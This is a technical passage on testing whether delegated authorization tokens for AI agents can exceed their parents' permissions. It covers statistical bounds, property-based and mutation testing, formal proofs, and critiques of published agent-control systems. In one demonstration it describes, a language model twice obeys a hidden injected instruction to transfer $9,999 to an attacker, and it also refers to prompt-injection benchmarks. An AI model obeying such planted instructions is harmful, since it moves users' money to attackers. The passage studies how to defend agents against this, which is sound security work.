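| Unreachable policy service | block the network connection | refuse |
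| Unreachable revocation service | block the connection until the stored list is too old | permit at first, then refuse |
| Timeout | delay the policy service's approval past the deadline | refuse, and send nothing when the approval arrives |

The unknown constraint belongs in a root token that the purchasing agent presents by itself. If it were in a child token, the software would refuse that token for an unlisted combination of types when comparing it with its parent, and the test would not show whether the software skips unknown constraints when it checks a payment.

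The expected result also depends on where in the token an unknown entry appears. AAT enforcement points ignore unknown entries at the top level, but Tenuo's 0.1 software, which has its own binary encoding, includes a test that requires an unknown top-level field to make the token unreadable. Testers therefore have to base the expected result on the format they use.

Besides being unreachable, a service may send an error, an empty reply or half of a reply, and software often handles each of these in separate code. The tester should cause each failure, then restore the service and confirm that the €150 payment succeeds again. It is also easy to overlook an approval that arrives late, because the agent has already received a refusal. If the software still acts on that approval, the company pays an invoice that its own records list as refused.

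The last three tests apply only to systems that rely on a policy or revocation service, which the AAT algorithm does not. The company first has to decide how old a stored list may be, because the correct test result depends on that limit. If the limit is five minutes, the tester could try a payment after four minutes and another after six.

### A success reply for a delegation that did not exist

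Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes two faults that an ordinary test could miss. Both occurred without an attacker in a production platform for companies. The platform had shared workspaces, each with its own access limits. When a user entered a workspace, the software was supposed to bind the session to it, so that later actions could reach only that workspace's resources.

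In one case, the binding failed but the interface returned HTTP 200, the success code. The user believed the workspace's limits applied, but later actions ran without them, and the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken effect. In the other case, when the binding failed, a component that checked logins fell back from the workspace's limits to the user's general access. The requests then succeeded with more authority than anyone had intended.

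The engineers fixed both faults by making workspace entry and the request fail if the binding fails. According to Tallam, competent engineers made the original choices because they wanted the platform to keep working when one part failed. The account covers three incidents on one unnamed platform, the third involving unverified software packages, so it shows that such faults happen but not how often.

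A tester who checked only the success code would have recorded a pass, and so would one who also opened a document inside the workspace, because general access covered that too. To expose the fault, the tester has to attempt something that general access permits but access limited to the workspace would not.

The equivalent in the payment example is a child token that fails to load, after which the software quietly uses the purchasing agent's token. The tester should break the loading of the child token and ask the payment agent to pay supplier B €150. This action is outside the child and inside the parent:

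a ∈ A(parent) and a ∉ A(child)

This reverses the condition for a widened token, because here the tester is looking for a child token that has no effect. The enforcement point should refuse the payment, and it should also refuse a €150 payment to supplier A until the child token works again. If the agent also has a standing bank login, the tester should add a payment to supplier C, which only the login permits.

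### What to measure

Each attempt with a widened token has one of three outcomes. If the action takes effect, the token was wrongly accepted, even if the reply reports a refusal. If the enforcement point refuses the action for the expected reason, the test passes. If it refuses for another reason, or for one the tester cannot determine, the test is inconclusive until the tester repairs it and runs it again. Counting inconclusive refusals as passes makes a test suite look stronger than it is.

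Testers should count wrong refusals separately, using attempts with valid tokens. They should exclude refusals that the format requires, such as when an AAT enforcement point refuses a list of amounts under a parent's range, but these are still worth recording as a drawback of the format.

Coverage is the third measure. For AATs, a natural unit is the pair of constraint types in parent and child. Testing all 81 pairs, as Niyikiza requires, takes at least 91 cases:

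| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Cases for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always valid, because the parent is a wildcard | 9 | one to accept | 9 |
| Valid or invalid depending on the values | 10 | one to accept, one to refuse | 20 |
| Never valid | 62 | one to refuse | 62 |
| All pairs | 81 | | 91 |

For the 62 pairs that are never valid, the tester should choose values that would widen the authority. If the parent allows a range up to €500, a child list of €100 and €800 is a better test than €100 and €200, because an enforcement point that accepted it would allow an €800 payment.

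Ninety-one cases are a starting point, since they contain only one value for each situation and no tests for times, names, depth or failures. The report should also state the coverage of those tests and which enforcement points and links of the chain the tester tried. It should list what the tester presented, because a result of "no wrong acceptances" means little without that list.

### Zero acceptances in 300 trials

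Suppose a program generates 300 widened tokens at random and the enforcement point refuses every one. Let p be the chance that it accepts a widened token drawn at random by this program. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no acceptances is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%. An enforcement point that accepted 1% of these tokens would therefore survive the whole series about once in twenty times. The usual upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the chance exactly 5%:

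p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of the bound. The method behind the bound gives a correct upper limit in at least 95% of repeated series. This does not mean that this particular system has a 95% chance of being safe, and the system could still wrongly accept several tokens in every thousand.

The bound also shrinks slowly, and it applies only to the mixture of tokens that the program generates. If the tester divides 300 trials evenly among ten kinds of widening, each kind gets only 30.

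| Refusals without an acceptance | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Dividing 300 trials among all 81 pairs of constraint types would leave three or four for each, too few to learn much about any single pair. Presenting the same token 300 times is even less informative. If the software always gives the same answer to the same input, the repeats are not independent and amount to one trial.

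The test doesn't show how often the enforcement point accepts kinds of token that the program never generates. Suppose the code accepts every child with an empty constraint map, but the program always writes at least one constraint. The enforcement point will refuse all 300 tokens, even though it would accept any child with an empty map. Even if each generated token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an empty map, a series of 300 would contain none about 74% of the time.

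An attacker who finds the empty map can use it for every payment, so a fault that is rare among the tester's randomly generated cases may be present in every token the attacker sends. Tests for each known kind of widening therefore come first, and a single wrong acceptance calls for a correction instead of an estimate of its frequency. Randomly generated cases are still useful for finding combinations that nobody thought to write down.

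## What proofs and generated tests add to hand-written ones

Hand-written tests cover only the widened tokens that somebody thought of. A proof can cover every token a format allows, but it is about a mathematical model of the rules rather than the code an enforcement point runs. Developers of security software disagree about whether tests or proofs are better evidence.

### The argument over verified code

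In February 2026, CE Labs and Symbolic Software argued about libcrux, a cryptographic library. CE Labs develops it using formal verification, in which software checks a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. CE Labs wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that it had found three, two in the specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and one in a correctness proof that CE Labs' documentation claims is complete. This is only Symbolic Software's account, and the companies may also disagree about whether an error in a specification counts as a bug in verified code.

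Proving that code meets its specification makes little difference to a user if the specification is wrong. Suppose a specification for payment tokens required only that a child's maximum not exceed its parent's. A developer could prove that the code met this specification, yet a child that dropped the parent's minimum of €0 would still permit negative payments. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, therefore advises engineers to check what a specification means before they produce the code or the proof.

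A program can also have faults in code that its proof doesn't cover. *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program with a machine-checked proof. Fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, found two bugs in 105 million runs. Both were outside the verified code, which supporters of proofs can cite in their favor, though supporters of testing can answer that people run the whole program.

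*Rust testing or verifying*, by a member of a Google team, adds that a proof won't reveal wrong assumptions about other software, and that even a thorough test plan can miss bugs. In response, the team adapted a testing library to work with verification tools too.

### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a program generates inputs and checks that a general statement holds for each result. For non-expansion, the statement is that no accepted child delegation permits an action its parent does not.

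```
repeat 10,000 times:
    parent = random token
    child  = random token
    action = random action
    if accepts(parent, child) and permits(child, action):
        check that permits(parent, action)
```

Here `accepts` is the comparison code under test, and `permits` decides whether one token allows one action. The tester doesn't have to work out the right answer for each pair, but `permits` needs its own tests, because an error there could hide a widened token.

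This version rarely tests anything useful. Suppose there are four action classes and ten suppliers, and each token includes each of them with probability ½. Maximum amounts and validity windows are also random. Now suppose that `accepts` lacks the comparison of expiry times. To expose the fault, the child must end later than its parent but stay within it in every other respect, and the action must fall in the extra time while meeting the child's other limits. The chance of this is

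(1/4)(3/4)³ × (1/4)(3/4)⁹ × 1/6 × 1/15 ≈ 0.000022

The first two factors are the probabilities that the classes and the suppliers meet two conditions. Both tokens must include the class or supplier named in the action (1/4), and the child must not include any other that the parent lacks (3/4 for each other one). The last two factors are the probabilities that the amounts and the times are in a suitable order. The product is about one in 45,000, so a run of 10,000 repetitions would miss the fault about 80% of the time.

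A better generator starts from a valid child and widens one limit.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    parent = random token
    child  = random narrowing of parent
    check that accepts(parent, child)

    wider  = child with one limit moved past the parent's
    action = an action that wider permits
             and parent refuses
    check that not accepts(parent, wider)
```

If the program picks one of five limits each time, about 2,000 of the 10,000 repetitions will widen the expiry time. The first check catches a comparison that refuses everything. The test can also present `wider` to the whole enforcement point and attempt `action`. However, the generator now contains the tester's own idea of widening and could leave out a case such as the empty constraint map, so some fully random pairs are worth keeping.

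Version 0.1.0-beta.22 of Tenuo's software has a generated test that gives the parent a range and the child a single value. The value falls inside the range about a third of the time, so the test checks both acceptance and refusal. It seldom checks the edges, because the value is one of 3,000 whole numbers and only one of them is one above the maximum. If each number is equally likely and the test runs 256 cases, the usual default, it has about a 92% chance of missing a comparison that wrongly accepts that value. A hand-written test of that value would find the error on the first run.

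Hand-written tests check only the inputs someone thought to include, so they can miss bugs. The documentation for proptest, the library that generates Tenuo's test cases, describes a date parser that passes five hand-picked tests and then crashes in use.

Some faults appear only after several delegations. *ERC-8370*, a proposed standard for giving agents inheritable spending mandates on a blockchain, describes a search for such faults in which four language models proposed sequences of calls without being told which checks existed. Every proposal was then run on the deployed contract or a local copy. Only the results of these runs counted, so wrong guesses did no harm. Three of the models produced real findings. In one, the contract deducted each child's budget from its immediate parent's. This stopped siblings from each receiving the full amount, but the same problem could still arise as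 the chain got deeper.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing examines the test suite. The tester copies the enforcement code, introduces one fault, for example by deleting the comparison of expiry times, and runs every test on the copy. If a test fails, the suite can detect that fault. If every test passes, either the suite never exercises the affected rule or another check has the same effect.

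The AAT child expires at 10:30, half an hour after its parent. If the suite presents it only at 10:15, every test still passes with the expiry comparison deleted, because the root's expiry blocks the payment. A test at 09:15, when the root is still valid, would fail without the comparison.

Other changes to the code should make other tests fail.

| Deliberate fault | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
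| Compare the last token only with the root | limits of €500, €200 and €400, with a payment of €300 |
| Require a child's maximum to be lower than its parent's, not just equal | a valid child with the parent's €500 maximum |
| Compare exclusion lists as if they were lists of permitted suppliers | a child that excludes only C under a parent that excludes C and D |
| Skip unknown constraints | a root with an invented constraint type |

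A second generated test from Tenuo covers ranges of internet addresses, and every child range it generates is narrower than its parent. The test would therefore still pass if a developer changed the code to accept any child range. Another test in the suite may catch that change, and running the whole suite on the changed code would show whether one does. The address-range test also skips any pair of ranges that the software cannot read, without reporting how many it skipped.

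Extra protection can make the results of mutation testing harder to interpret. If an enforcement point also tests each payment against every token in the chain, it refuses a €600 payment under the €800 child even when the comparison between parent and child has been deleted. The tester then needs a €400 payment, which only the comparison would refuse. Mutation testing also can't find a check that nobody wrote, so it would not have revealed the missing check in iOS.

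### Bounded model checking and SMT solving

Formal methods can check the comparison rules before anyone writes code for them. Niyikiza's draft reports using Alloy for constraints on sets, Z3 for constraints on numbers and structure, and property-based tests for the code.

In Alloy, the user describes a system as sets and relations, then states a property and a maximum size. Alloy searches every case up to that size for one that breaks the property, a method called bounded model checking. *Abstract Alloy Instances* gives an example about university classes, in which instructors and assistants may grade assignments and no student should grade their own. With at most three items of each kind, Alloy finds a counterexample in which someone who may grade a class's assignment also has to complete it.

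Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. To check the rule for ranges, one asks it for a parent range, a child range and a value v such that

child min ≥ parent min,
child max ≤ parent max,
child min ≤ v ≤ child max, and
v < parent min or v > parent max

The first two lines state the rule, and the last two describe a value that the child permits and the parent refuses. No numbers meet all these conditions, so the rule is sound for ranges of any size. Without the first line, the solver could return a parent minimum of €0, a child minimum of −€100 and a payment of −€50.

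The solver may treat numbers as exact where the code rounds them. Tenuo's range test converts the bounds to 64-bit floating-point numbers, which cannot distinguish all whole numbers above 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion). This hardly matters for payments, but it could let a range of long account numbers include one more than the issuer intended.

#### What eight constraints and eight values leave open

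The June version of the draft reports that bounded model checking found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values. With eight possible values, a list can be any of 2⁸ = 256 sets, which gives 65,536 pairs of parent and child lists, of which 3⁸ = 6,561 are valid. Combinations of constraints add many more cases, too many for anyone to test by hand.

Real tokens can be larger, since the draft recommends that enforcement points accept up to 64 constraints per tool and 32 levels of nesting. Moscato, Pombo and Frias (2014) call Alloy's analysis partial because it only checks cases up to a set size, and warn that it may not suit critical applications.

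For simple lists, limiting the search to eight values is probably not a serious weakness. If the rule wrongly accepted a child with a thousand suppliers, at least one of them would be missing from the parent's list. The rule checks each supplier separately, so it would also wrongly accept a child with only that supplier, and the search would find that case.

The draft reports only a bounded result for nested constraints. Under the rule for "all", each of the parent's constraints must have an equally strict or stricter one in the child, so a value that satisfies every constraint in the child also satisfies every constraint in the parent, however many there are. Repeating this argument for each level of nesting, along with a similar one for "any", would remove the bound.

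A bounded search of the rules also can't find coding errors. A program that stopped reading a list after 50 entries would be correct in every case Alloy examined. But if the parent excluded 51 suppliers, the enforcement point would accept a child that dropped the last exclusion.

Niyikiza describes the verification as "in progress", and the published result has not changed since the March version. Version 0.2.3 of Tenuo's software, which Tenuo labels "Production/Stable", supports text patterns, regular expressions and address ranges. None of these are among the nine constraint types in the June draft, so even a finished proof for those nine would not cover everything the software accepts.

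Tenuo's beta software also differed from the Alloy model. It refused to let a child remove alternatives from a parent's "any" constraint, which both the model and the draft's rules allow. This error is on the safe side because it blocks a valid child rather than accepting an invalid one. But a test meant to keep the code consistent with the model still passed, because its expected result matched the code's existing behavior instead of the model.

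### The no-expansion theorem in GUARDTs

A proof by induction can cover delegation chains of any length. *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026) gives one for documents shared without a central server. Each participant's device keeps a copy and accepts or rejects changes to it. In the paper's example, Alice owns a travel plan and lets Bob edit its inspection records, and Bob lets Eve edit the record for one valve.

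A delegation lists the parts of the document that its recipient may read and write. Alice's original authority is valid by definition. Any other delegation is valid only if

1. its parent is valid,
2. the recipient of the parent signed it, and
3. its permitted parts lie within the parent's.

The theorem concerns a group of malicious devices that work together. Take any valid delegation d signed by a member of the group. The theorem shows that somewhere above d in the chain is a delegation g, signed by an honest device or forming the root, which gave a member of the group at least as much authority as d:

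A(d) ⊆ A(g)

If the group includes the owner, it already has full authority and cannot gain any. Otherwise, let g be the first delegation, going up the chain from d, that is the root or has an honest signer. Members of the group signed every delegation between d and g, including the one directly below g. By the second condition, the recipient of g signed that one, so the recipient is a member of the group. By the third condition, each delegation permits no more than the one above it, so d permits no more than g.

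If Bob and Eve conspire, they can delegate the inspection records back and forth as often as they like without gaining access to Alice's expenses. They can still use all the access that others gave either of them, but no chain of delegations can expand it.

The theorem assumes that nobody can forge a signature or find two inputs with the same hash, and that each device's private key stays secret. It also assumes that the delegation has met the three conditions. Since the third condition is non-expansion itself, the theorem shows that checking each link is enough, even against conspirators, but not that a particular program compares the parts of the document correctly.

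The permissions cover only reading and writing parts of a document, with no amounts or validity windows. The same induction would work for payment tokens if the comparison at each link were sound for those limits too. Kuessner and colleagues also exclude misuse of legitimate permissions, such as Eve writing nonsense in the valve record.

In their approach, a device that has not yet received a revocation accepts Eve's change and later rebuilds the document without it. This would not suit payments, because a company cannot count on getting a payment back.

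The experiments measured only speed. Creating, sending and receiving an update took about 114 microseconds, including about four for access control. Every update was authorised, because refused updates would have made the system look faster than it was. The theorem therefore comes without a test that the running software refuses unauthorised updates.

### How Cedar connects a proof to production code

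The developers of Amazon's Cedar language write each core component twice. AWS says they first write a readable model in Lean, a language with a proof checker, and prove important properties of it. They then write faster production code in Rust. One property proved of the model, according to the CNCF, which has hosted Cedar since October 2025, is that a rule denying an action overrides any rule that allows it.

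The proofs apply only to the model, so the developers compare the two programs using differential testing, which Brubaker and colleagues used on certificates. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes generating millions of random policies, requests and data about users and resources, and running both programs on them. The developers save a small set of these inputs to rerun after later changes. For parts without a model, such as the code that reads policies, they use property-based tests.

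By 2026, according to Pant, they were running about 100 million comparisons every night. The Lean project's website reports that the model takes 5 microseconds per test, so running it for all of those comparisons would take less than nine minutes. The model is about a tenth the size of the production code, which makes it easier to review.

This work has found bugs. *A Lean Formalization of Cedar* (Shah, 2024) reports 25 found by comparing the programs and four found through failed proof attempts, when the model was still written in Dafny. Slides by luxas.dev give a different count of at least 21 bugs found by these methods and nine missed. On that count, the methods missed nearly a third of the known bugs, although the project won't release a version until the generated tests pass.

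As with certificates, a mistake that both programs share goes unnoticed, which is a particular risk if the same people write both. Even if Cedar itself is correct, users are still responsible, according to Cedar's documentation, for a schema that correctly describes their data. If the company's schema treats a supplier's trading name and its account number as unrelated, the policy will be wrong in a way that Cedar's proofs do not cover.

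Most of this evidence is about how Cedar decides individual requests. Developers of a delegation system that compares Cedar policies would have to test that comparison separately, with widened tokens.

Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes translating Rust code into Lean and proving theorems about the translation. This removes the risk that a separate model differs from the code, but the translation has to be correct. The company has applied the method to cryptographic functions and other critical code for the Ethereum blockchain.

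### Which errors each method can find

| Method | Errors it can find | Errors it cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tests | known mistakes, especially at exact limits | combinations that nobody thought of |
| Property-based testing | unexpected combinations of limits | faults that need a token the generator never makes |
| Mutation testing | rules that the test suite does not exercise | checks that nobody wrote |
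| Bounded model checking | rules that fail in a small example | faults that need a larger example, and coding errors |
| SMT solving | rules that fail for some number, however large | differences between the solver's numbers and the code's |
| Proof by induction | gaps in the reasoning about long chains | false assumptions and errors in unverified code |
| Comparing a model with the code | coding errors that change an answer | mistakes that both share |

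For a company that uses an existing token format, the first three methods are the most practical, because they run on the company's own software and don't require a specialist in proofs. The designers of a format have more reason to prove the comparison rules, since an error in them would affect every correct implementation. *Automated GUMBOX Property-Based Testing of Thread Components*, from the documentation for HAMR, a toolkit for embedded software, recommends generated tests both before a proof, as a low-effort trial run, and afterwards, to check what the proof assumes.

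None of these methods can detect a root token that was too broad from the start.

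## What published agent systems have tested, and why gaps remain

Five systems published in 2026 apply the rule that a delegation must not exceed its parent to AI agents: the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), SentinelAgent, the Agent Control Protocol, AgentCap and InterSAGE. Four come with test results, but most of these concern forged signatures, hostile instructions or other faults rather than correctly signed child tokens that exceed their parents.

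### How the five systems apply the rule

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds on Biscuit. The first block of a token contains the permitted tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. Each agent that delegates adds a block with narrower limits and a reason for the delegation. Prakash claims a block that adds a tool, raises the budget or extends the expiry "fails cryptographic verification".

In *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a central server called the Delegation Authority Service checks that a child token's permitted actions are a subset of the parent's before signing it. Agents cannot sign tokens themselves, so Patil claims that narrowing holds "by construction". This check covers only named actions, so it would not compare a limit of €800 with one of €500. The server also checks that the parent is still valid, but Patil's list of checks doesn't require the child to expire before its parent.

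*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) uses signed tokens that list capabilities, a resource, an expiry time, a delegation limit and the hash of the parent. Fernandez claims that a delegated agent's permissions are "always a strict subset" of the delegator's and that each delegation is verified cryptographically. Taken literally, this means a tester would expect the protocol to refuse a child token with the same permissions as its parent, which Niyikiza's format allows.

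Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, avoid most comparisons by letting very little change. A policy engine issues a short-lived token for each tool call it approves, and a gateway checks the token before the tool runs. If a, r, b, e and d are the parent's action, resource, number of permitted calls, expiry and remaining depth, a child must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

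An agent with a token for a folder therefore cannot create a child token for a single file in it. In return, the gateway never has to check whether one resource name covers another.

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a signed identity card that lists everything it could ever be allowed to do. When an agent delegates, trusted software called the kernel checks that the child's capabilities are within the parent's, and a registry issues the child's card. Zou and colleagues claim that nobody could add a capability without forging a signature.

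The table shows what the tests of these claims involved.

| System | Respects widened | Cases and refusals | Widened tokens correctly signed | Author of the tests | Code and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIP | action class, parameter (budget), validity window | 100 of 100 refused | not reported | the system's author | code public |
| SentinelAgent | action class | at least one attack, refused | not reported | the system's author | both described as open source |
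| Agent Control Protocol | unknown | 73 test cases for the whole protocol | unknown | published with the protocol | public repository |
| AgentCap | not reported | 9 of 9 refused, including reuse in other sessions | not reported | the system's authors | not reported |
| InterSAGE | none | none | no tests | no tests | not reported |

AIP has the most direct evidence, but no result in the table shows that a system refused a child token with a wider target.

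### Signatures and policy in AIP

Prakash's claim about cryptography does not match how Biscuit works. If the purchasing agent's token limits payments to €500 and the agent adds a correctly signed block that allows €800, every signature still verifies. The €800 limit has no effect because the €500 limit also applies.

In the next sentence, Prakash attributes the refusal to the Biscuit authorizer, which evaluates policy. The paper's threat table also lists policy checks as the defence against widening, but the accompanying text describes the defence as "a cryptographic guarantee, not a runtime policy".

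A payment of €400 with the €800 block should fail if AIP rejects any block that tries to widen authority, but succeed if AIP follows Biscuit's usual behaviour. Prakash reports that two verifiers, one written in Python and one in Rust, rejected all 100 attempts to add tools, raise budgets or extend expiry times. The report of these tests omits the action included in each attempt and the check that refused it. Both verifiers accepted valid chains in the speed tests, so they were not refusing everything.

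Prakash explains that, when an agent calls a tool, the verifier checks only that the declared budget is not negative and leaves total spending to other software. That check would not stop a €600 payment under a €500 limit. AIP's standard policy templates include a maximum budget, but it limits a payment only if the verifier supplies the payment's cost to the policy. To test the budget limit, a tester should therefore present the widened block and also try to spend the extra money.

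A separate set of 600 attacks doesn't test whether the verifier compares a token's permissions with its parent's. One of the six categories is called "scope widening", but in those attacks an agent with permission only to search tries to send an email. The verifier can refuse because the agent's own token doesn't allow email, without checking the parent. An ordinary signed token with no delegation features blocked the same attacks every time, which confirms that they don't test the comparison. The other categories are excessive depth, expired tokens, the wrong key, a missing reason for the delegation, and a token with one altered character.

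Each category consists of one attack run 100 times. If the runs repeat the same input, the 600 attempts amount to only six distinct tests. The 100 widening attempts at least covered changes to tools, budgets and expiry times. If they were independent random cases, the upper bound on the rate of wrong acceptances would be about 3% at 95% confidence. Prakash does not say how many attempts tested each kind of change, so no bound is available for any one kind.

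### SentinelAgent's 516 scenarios

Patil's benchmark, DelegationBench v4, contains 150 attacks and 366 legitimate scenarios from 13 areas of government work. SentinelAgent stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate scenario. None of the benchmark's attack categories involves a child token that exceeds its parent.

The category closest to a widened-token test contains 30 attacks in which an agent with one permission tries to use an interface that requires another, such as an agent that may only read records trying to write them. SentinelAgent refuses because the agent's token does not list that interface. Another category includes expired tokens, which can also be refused without checking the parent token. Patil attributes every refusal in the benchmark to a check on the stated purpose, the interface or the type of output. A version of SentinelAgent that never compared a child's permissions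 with its parent's might therefore have achieved the same score.

Patil calculates from the 150 refusals that the true detection rate is at least 97.5%, at 95% confidence. That figure can apply only to attacks like those in the benchmark, so it doesn't measure how often widened child tokens are detected.

Patil offers a better test in arguing that all seven of SentinelAgent's security properties are necessary. For each property, Patil wrote an attack that fails when all seven are active and succeeds when that one is removed. One of these attacks tries to gain wider permissions, and it succeeds only without the narrowing rule. This is mutation testing, and it shows that the refusal depends on the rule. But Patil tests the rule with only one attack and doesn't describe the token or request it used.

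Other tests may have covered the rule. Patil reports that four of the properties, including narrowing, held in all 48 stress tests, but does not say how many of the tests concerned narrowing. In another series, the server blocked all 45 attacks. Eight of them probed the boundaries of an agent's permissions, but Patil does not say whether any of the eight asked for a wider child token. Patil calls this series an "independent red team", but the paper names no outside testers, so "independent" seems to refer to the different methods of attack.

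Patil acknowledges that the same person designed the benchmark and the defence, and that the attack categories were designed so that the three checks could catch them. An outside group could write child tokens that Patil did not think of, such as one that keeps its parent's permissions but expires an hour after the parent does. Testing SentinelAgent on that token would be informative because its published rule doesn't cover the case.

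### AgentCap's nine attempts

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built five small scenarios to test parts of AgentCap separately. In the two that involve delegation, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. A token reused in another session is invalid even if it is no wider than its parent, so refusing it does not test whether AgentCap refuses widened tokens. Without a breakdown of the nine attempts, anywhere from one to eight could have involved widened tokens.

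The scenarios also included legitimate operations, all of which succeeded, so the system was not simply refusing everything. The paper also mentions a suite of 593 tests covering delegation, revocation and several other functions, but does not give the number for each.

AgentCap's gateway compares each child delegation with a snapshot of the parent's limits, taken when the agent delegated. If the delegating agent can write that snapshot, it could record that its parent allowed five calls when the parent allowed only one, then sign a child for three, which would look valid against the false snapshot. A separate test should therefore sign such a child correctly and check whether the gateway compares the snapshot with the real parent.

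### Risk scores in the Agent Control Protocol

Fernandez's main experiments address a different problem, in which a series of acceptable requests becomes harmful. In one, an agent requested 500 financial transfers, each valid by itself. A system without memory approved all 500. The Agent Control Protocol approved two, then began asking for human review, and refused outright after 11 requests.

Fernandez also checked a formal model of two agents across more than four billion distinct states. Fernandez's examples of safety properties are that the same request in the same state gets the same decision, that waiting periods work correctly, and that one agent's history does not affect another's. Even a check this large provides evidence about delegation only if at least one of the checked properties concerns delegation.

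A demonstration with a language model shows how a risk score could hide a failure to compare a token with its parent. The model twice followed a hidden instruction to transfer $9,999 to an attacker, and the protocol refused both times. It also refused a legitimate $50 transfer to a savings account. All three requests scored 80 points, 35 for the transfer and 45 for the restricted account type, which exceeded the refusal limit of 70. Fernandez chose the same account type for every transfer to keep the demonstration simple. A tester who presented a widened token for one of these transfers would see a refusal even if the software never made the comparison.

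The protocol's 73 test cases are in a public repository. They cover the whole protocol, so the total does not show how many contain a widened child token, or how those tokens exceed their parents.

### Explanations for the missing tests

One likely reason is that some designs make the rule true by definition. Patil says that narrowing depends on correct server code, just as a programming language's guarantees depend on a correct compiler. Zou and colleagues write that they prove their security properties, but they leave formal verification and adversarial testing to later work. They also assume that the kernel enforces the limits on delegation. If a programmer forgot the kernel's subset check, the kernel would approve a wider card, and the resulting signatures would be genuine.

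Patil checked six of SentinelAgent's properties in a formal model with 2,744,789 states and found no violation. But if the model assumes that the server issues only narrower tokens, no state can contain a widened one, so checking more states would not test whether the server refuses to widen a token. The result also applies only to the design, not to the roughly 350 lines of code that run the server.

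A claim can come to be accepted as fact when other papers repeat it in comparison tables. Patil's table lists AIP as narrowing authority, and a table by Zou and colleagues lists it as stopping a child delegation that exceeds its parent. Neither paper reports a test of AIP.

Demonstrations also seem to favour valid delegations, partly because researchers use them to measure speed. Prakash ran a complete delegation with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model ten times and found that AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. A widened token would have ended the run before there was anything to measure. Audits can also leave refusal untested. Hasbini advises security teams to sample delegation chains and check that every child is narrower than its parent. This could reveal an existing widened token, but not whether the enforcement point would refuse one.

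The evidence is mixed on whether researchers mistake signature tests for authority tests. Prakash, Fernandez, and Zou and colleagues all describe the comparison of permissions as cryptographic, which makes the two easy to confuse. A third of Prakash's 600 attacks used a wrong key or an altered token. But Prakash also ran the separate series of 100 widening attempts, so this confusion alone cannot explain the gaps in AIP's evidence.

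The lack of an agreed order for permission names only partly explains the gaps in testing, because each designer has already chosen a way around it and can test the resulting comparison. AgentCap requires identical actions and resources, SentinelAgent compares sets of names, and InterSAGE uses a fixed vocabulary. The missing order is a bigger obstacle to sharing tests between systems. For example, a child token with a different resource from its parent's is a widened token in one format and may be impossible to write in another. Wildcards also remain a problem within single systems. Patil warns that a pattern covering every address under "/api/records/" may permit too much, and one of Prakash's examples starts from a token for all tools, although AIP's simplest template only checks whether a tool is on a list.

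Existing benchmarks influence what researchers measure. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which together contain 2,003 attack cases, but made only nine attempts to misuse a delegation. On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o from 45.63% to 5.09%, and on GPT-5.4 from 33.23% to zero. Both benchmarks measure prompt injection, so a system can get a perfect score without receiving a child token. Prompt injection is a serious threat and worth testing, but these scores are not evidence for non-expansion. Researchers can test both, as the evaluations of DelegateGuard and Bounded Agents did by including widened grants or delegation chains alongside prompt injection.

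A more practical explanation is that many agents have no delegation tokens to test. Hasbini cites an audit of 30 popular open-source agent projects, in which 93% used access keys with unrestricted scope and none gave each agent its own cryptographic identity. Prakash cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication requirement on any of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A team that gives every agent the same unrestricted key has no parent and child delegations to compare. These figures come from reports by other organisations and do not cover the whole industry, but they suggest that the rule is irrelevant to many current systems until their developers introduce narrower permissions.

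Tests may also be missing because no single team is responsible for them. Hasbini describes companies in which application developers define permissions, an identity team manages the tokens, and a security team handles revocation. Each team can test its own part without anyone testing a whole chain. This is plausible, but Hasbini offers no data on how often it happens.

### Chains with more than one parent

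Hasbini also argues that tests of individual delegations miss faults that appear only in a longer chain. This is too strong for a simple chain, because if each token stays within its parent, the last token stays within the root. When every separate test passes, the chain can still fail only if the tests did not check that all of each token's permissions fell within its parent's, or if conditions changed between tests. For instance, a permission for a folder may grow when somebody moves more files into it.

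An agent that receives authority from two parents is a stronger example. Suppose one token lets the payment agent pay supplier A up to €500, and another lets it pay supplier C up to €100. The agent then makes one child token for both suppliers with a limit of €500. Neither parent permits paying supplier C €500, but software that merged the two supplier lists and took the higher limit would accept the child token, because every supplier and amount in it appears in one of the parents.

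Hasbini recommends that a system either keep only what both parents permit or ask for authorisation again. In this example the parents have no supplier in common, so the first option would leave the agent with no authority to pay anyone. A third option is to keep the two tokens separate and require each payment to fit within one of them. A test for such a system should attempt a €300 payment to supplier C, because €300 is below the higher limit but above the limit for supplier C.

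### Public test cases

Some public tests exist, including Fernandez's 73 cases. Tenuo publishes token chains, signing keys and attack tests for its own format. Patil describes all 516 SentinelAgent scenarios as open source, and Prakash has published AIP's code. A developer who adopts one of these formats has at least some material to start from.

Most of these tests are still specific to one system. Prakash comes closest to the differential testing that exposed faults in certificate software, because AIP has two implementations, one in Rust and one in Python. Tokens made by either version work in the other, and Prakash reports that both accept and refuse the same tokens, even when the tests include malformed and expired ones. However, the same author designed both versions, so they could share a mistake about what counts as narrower.

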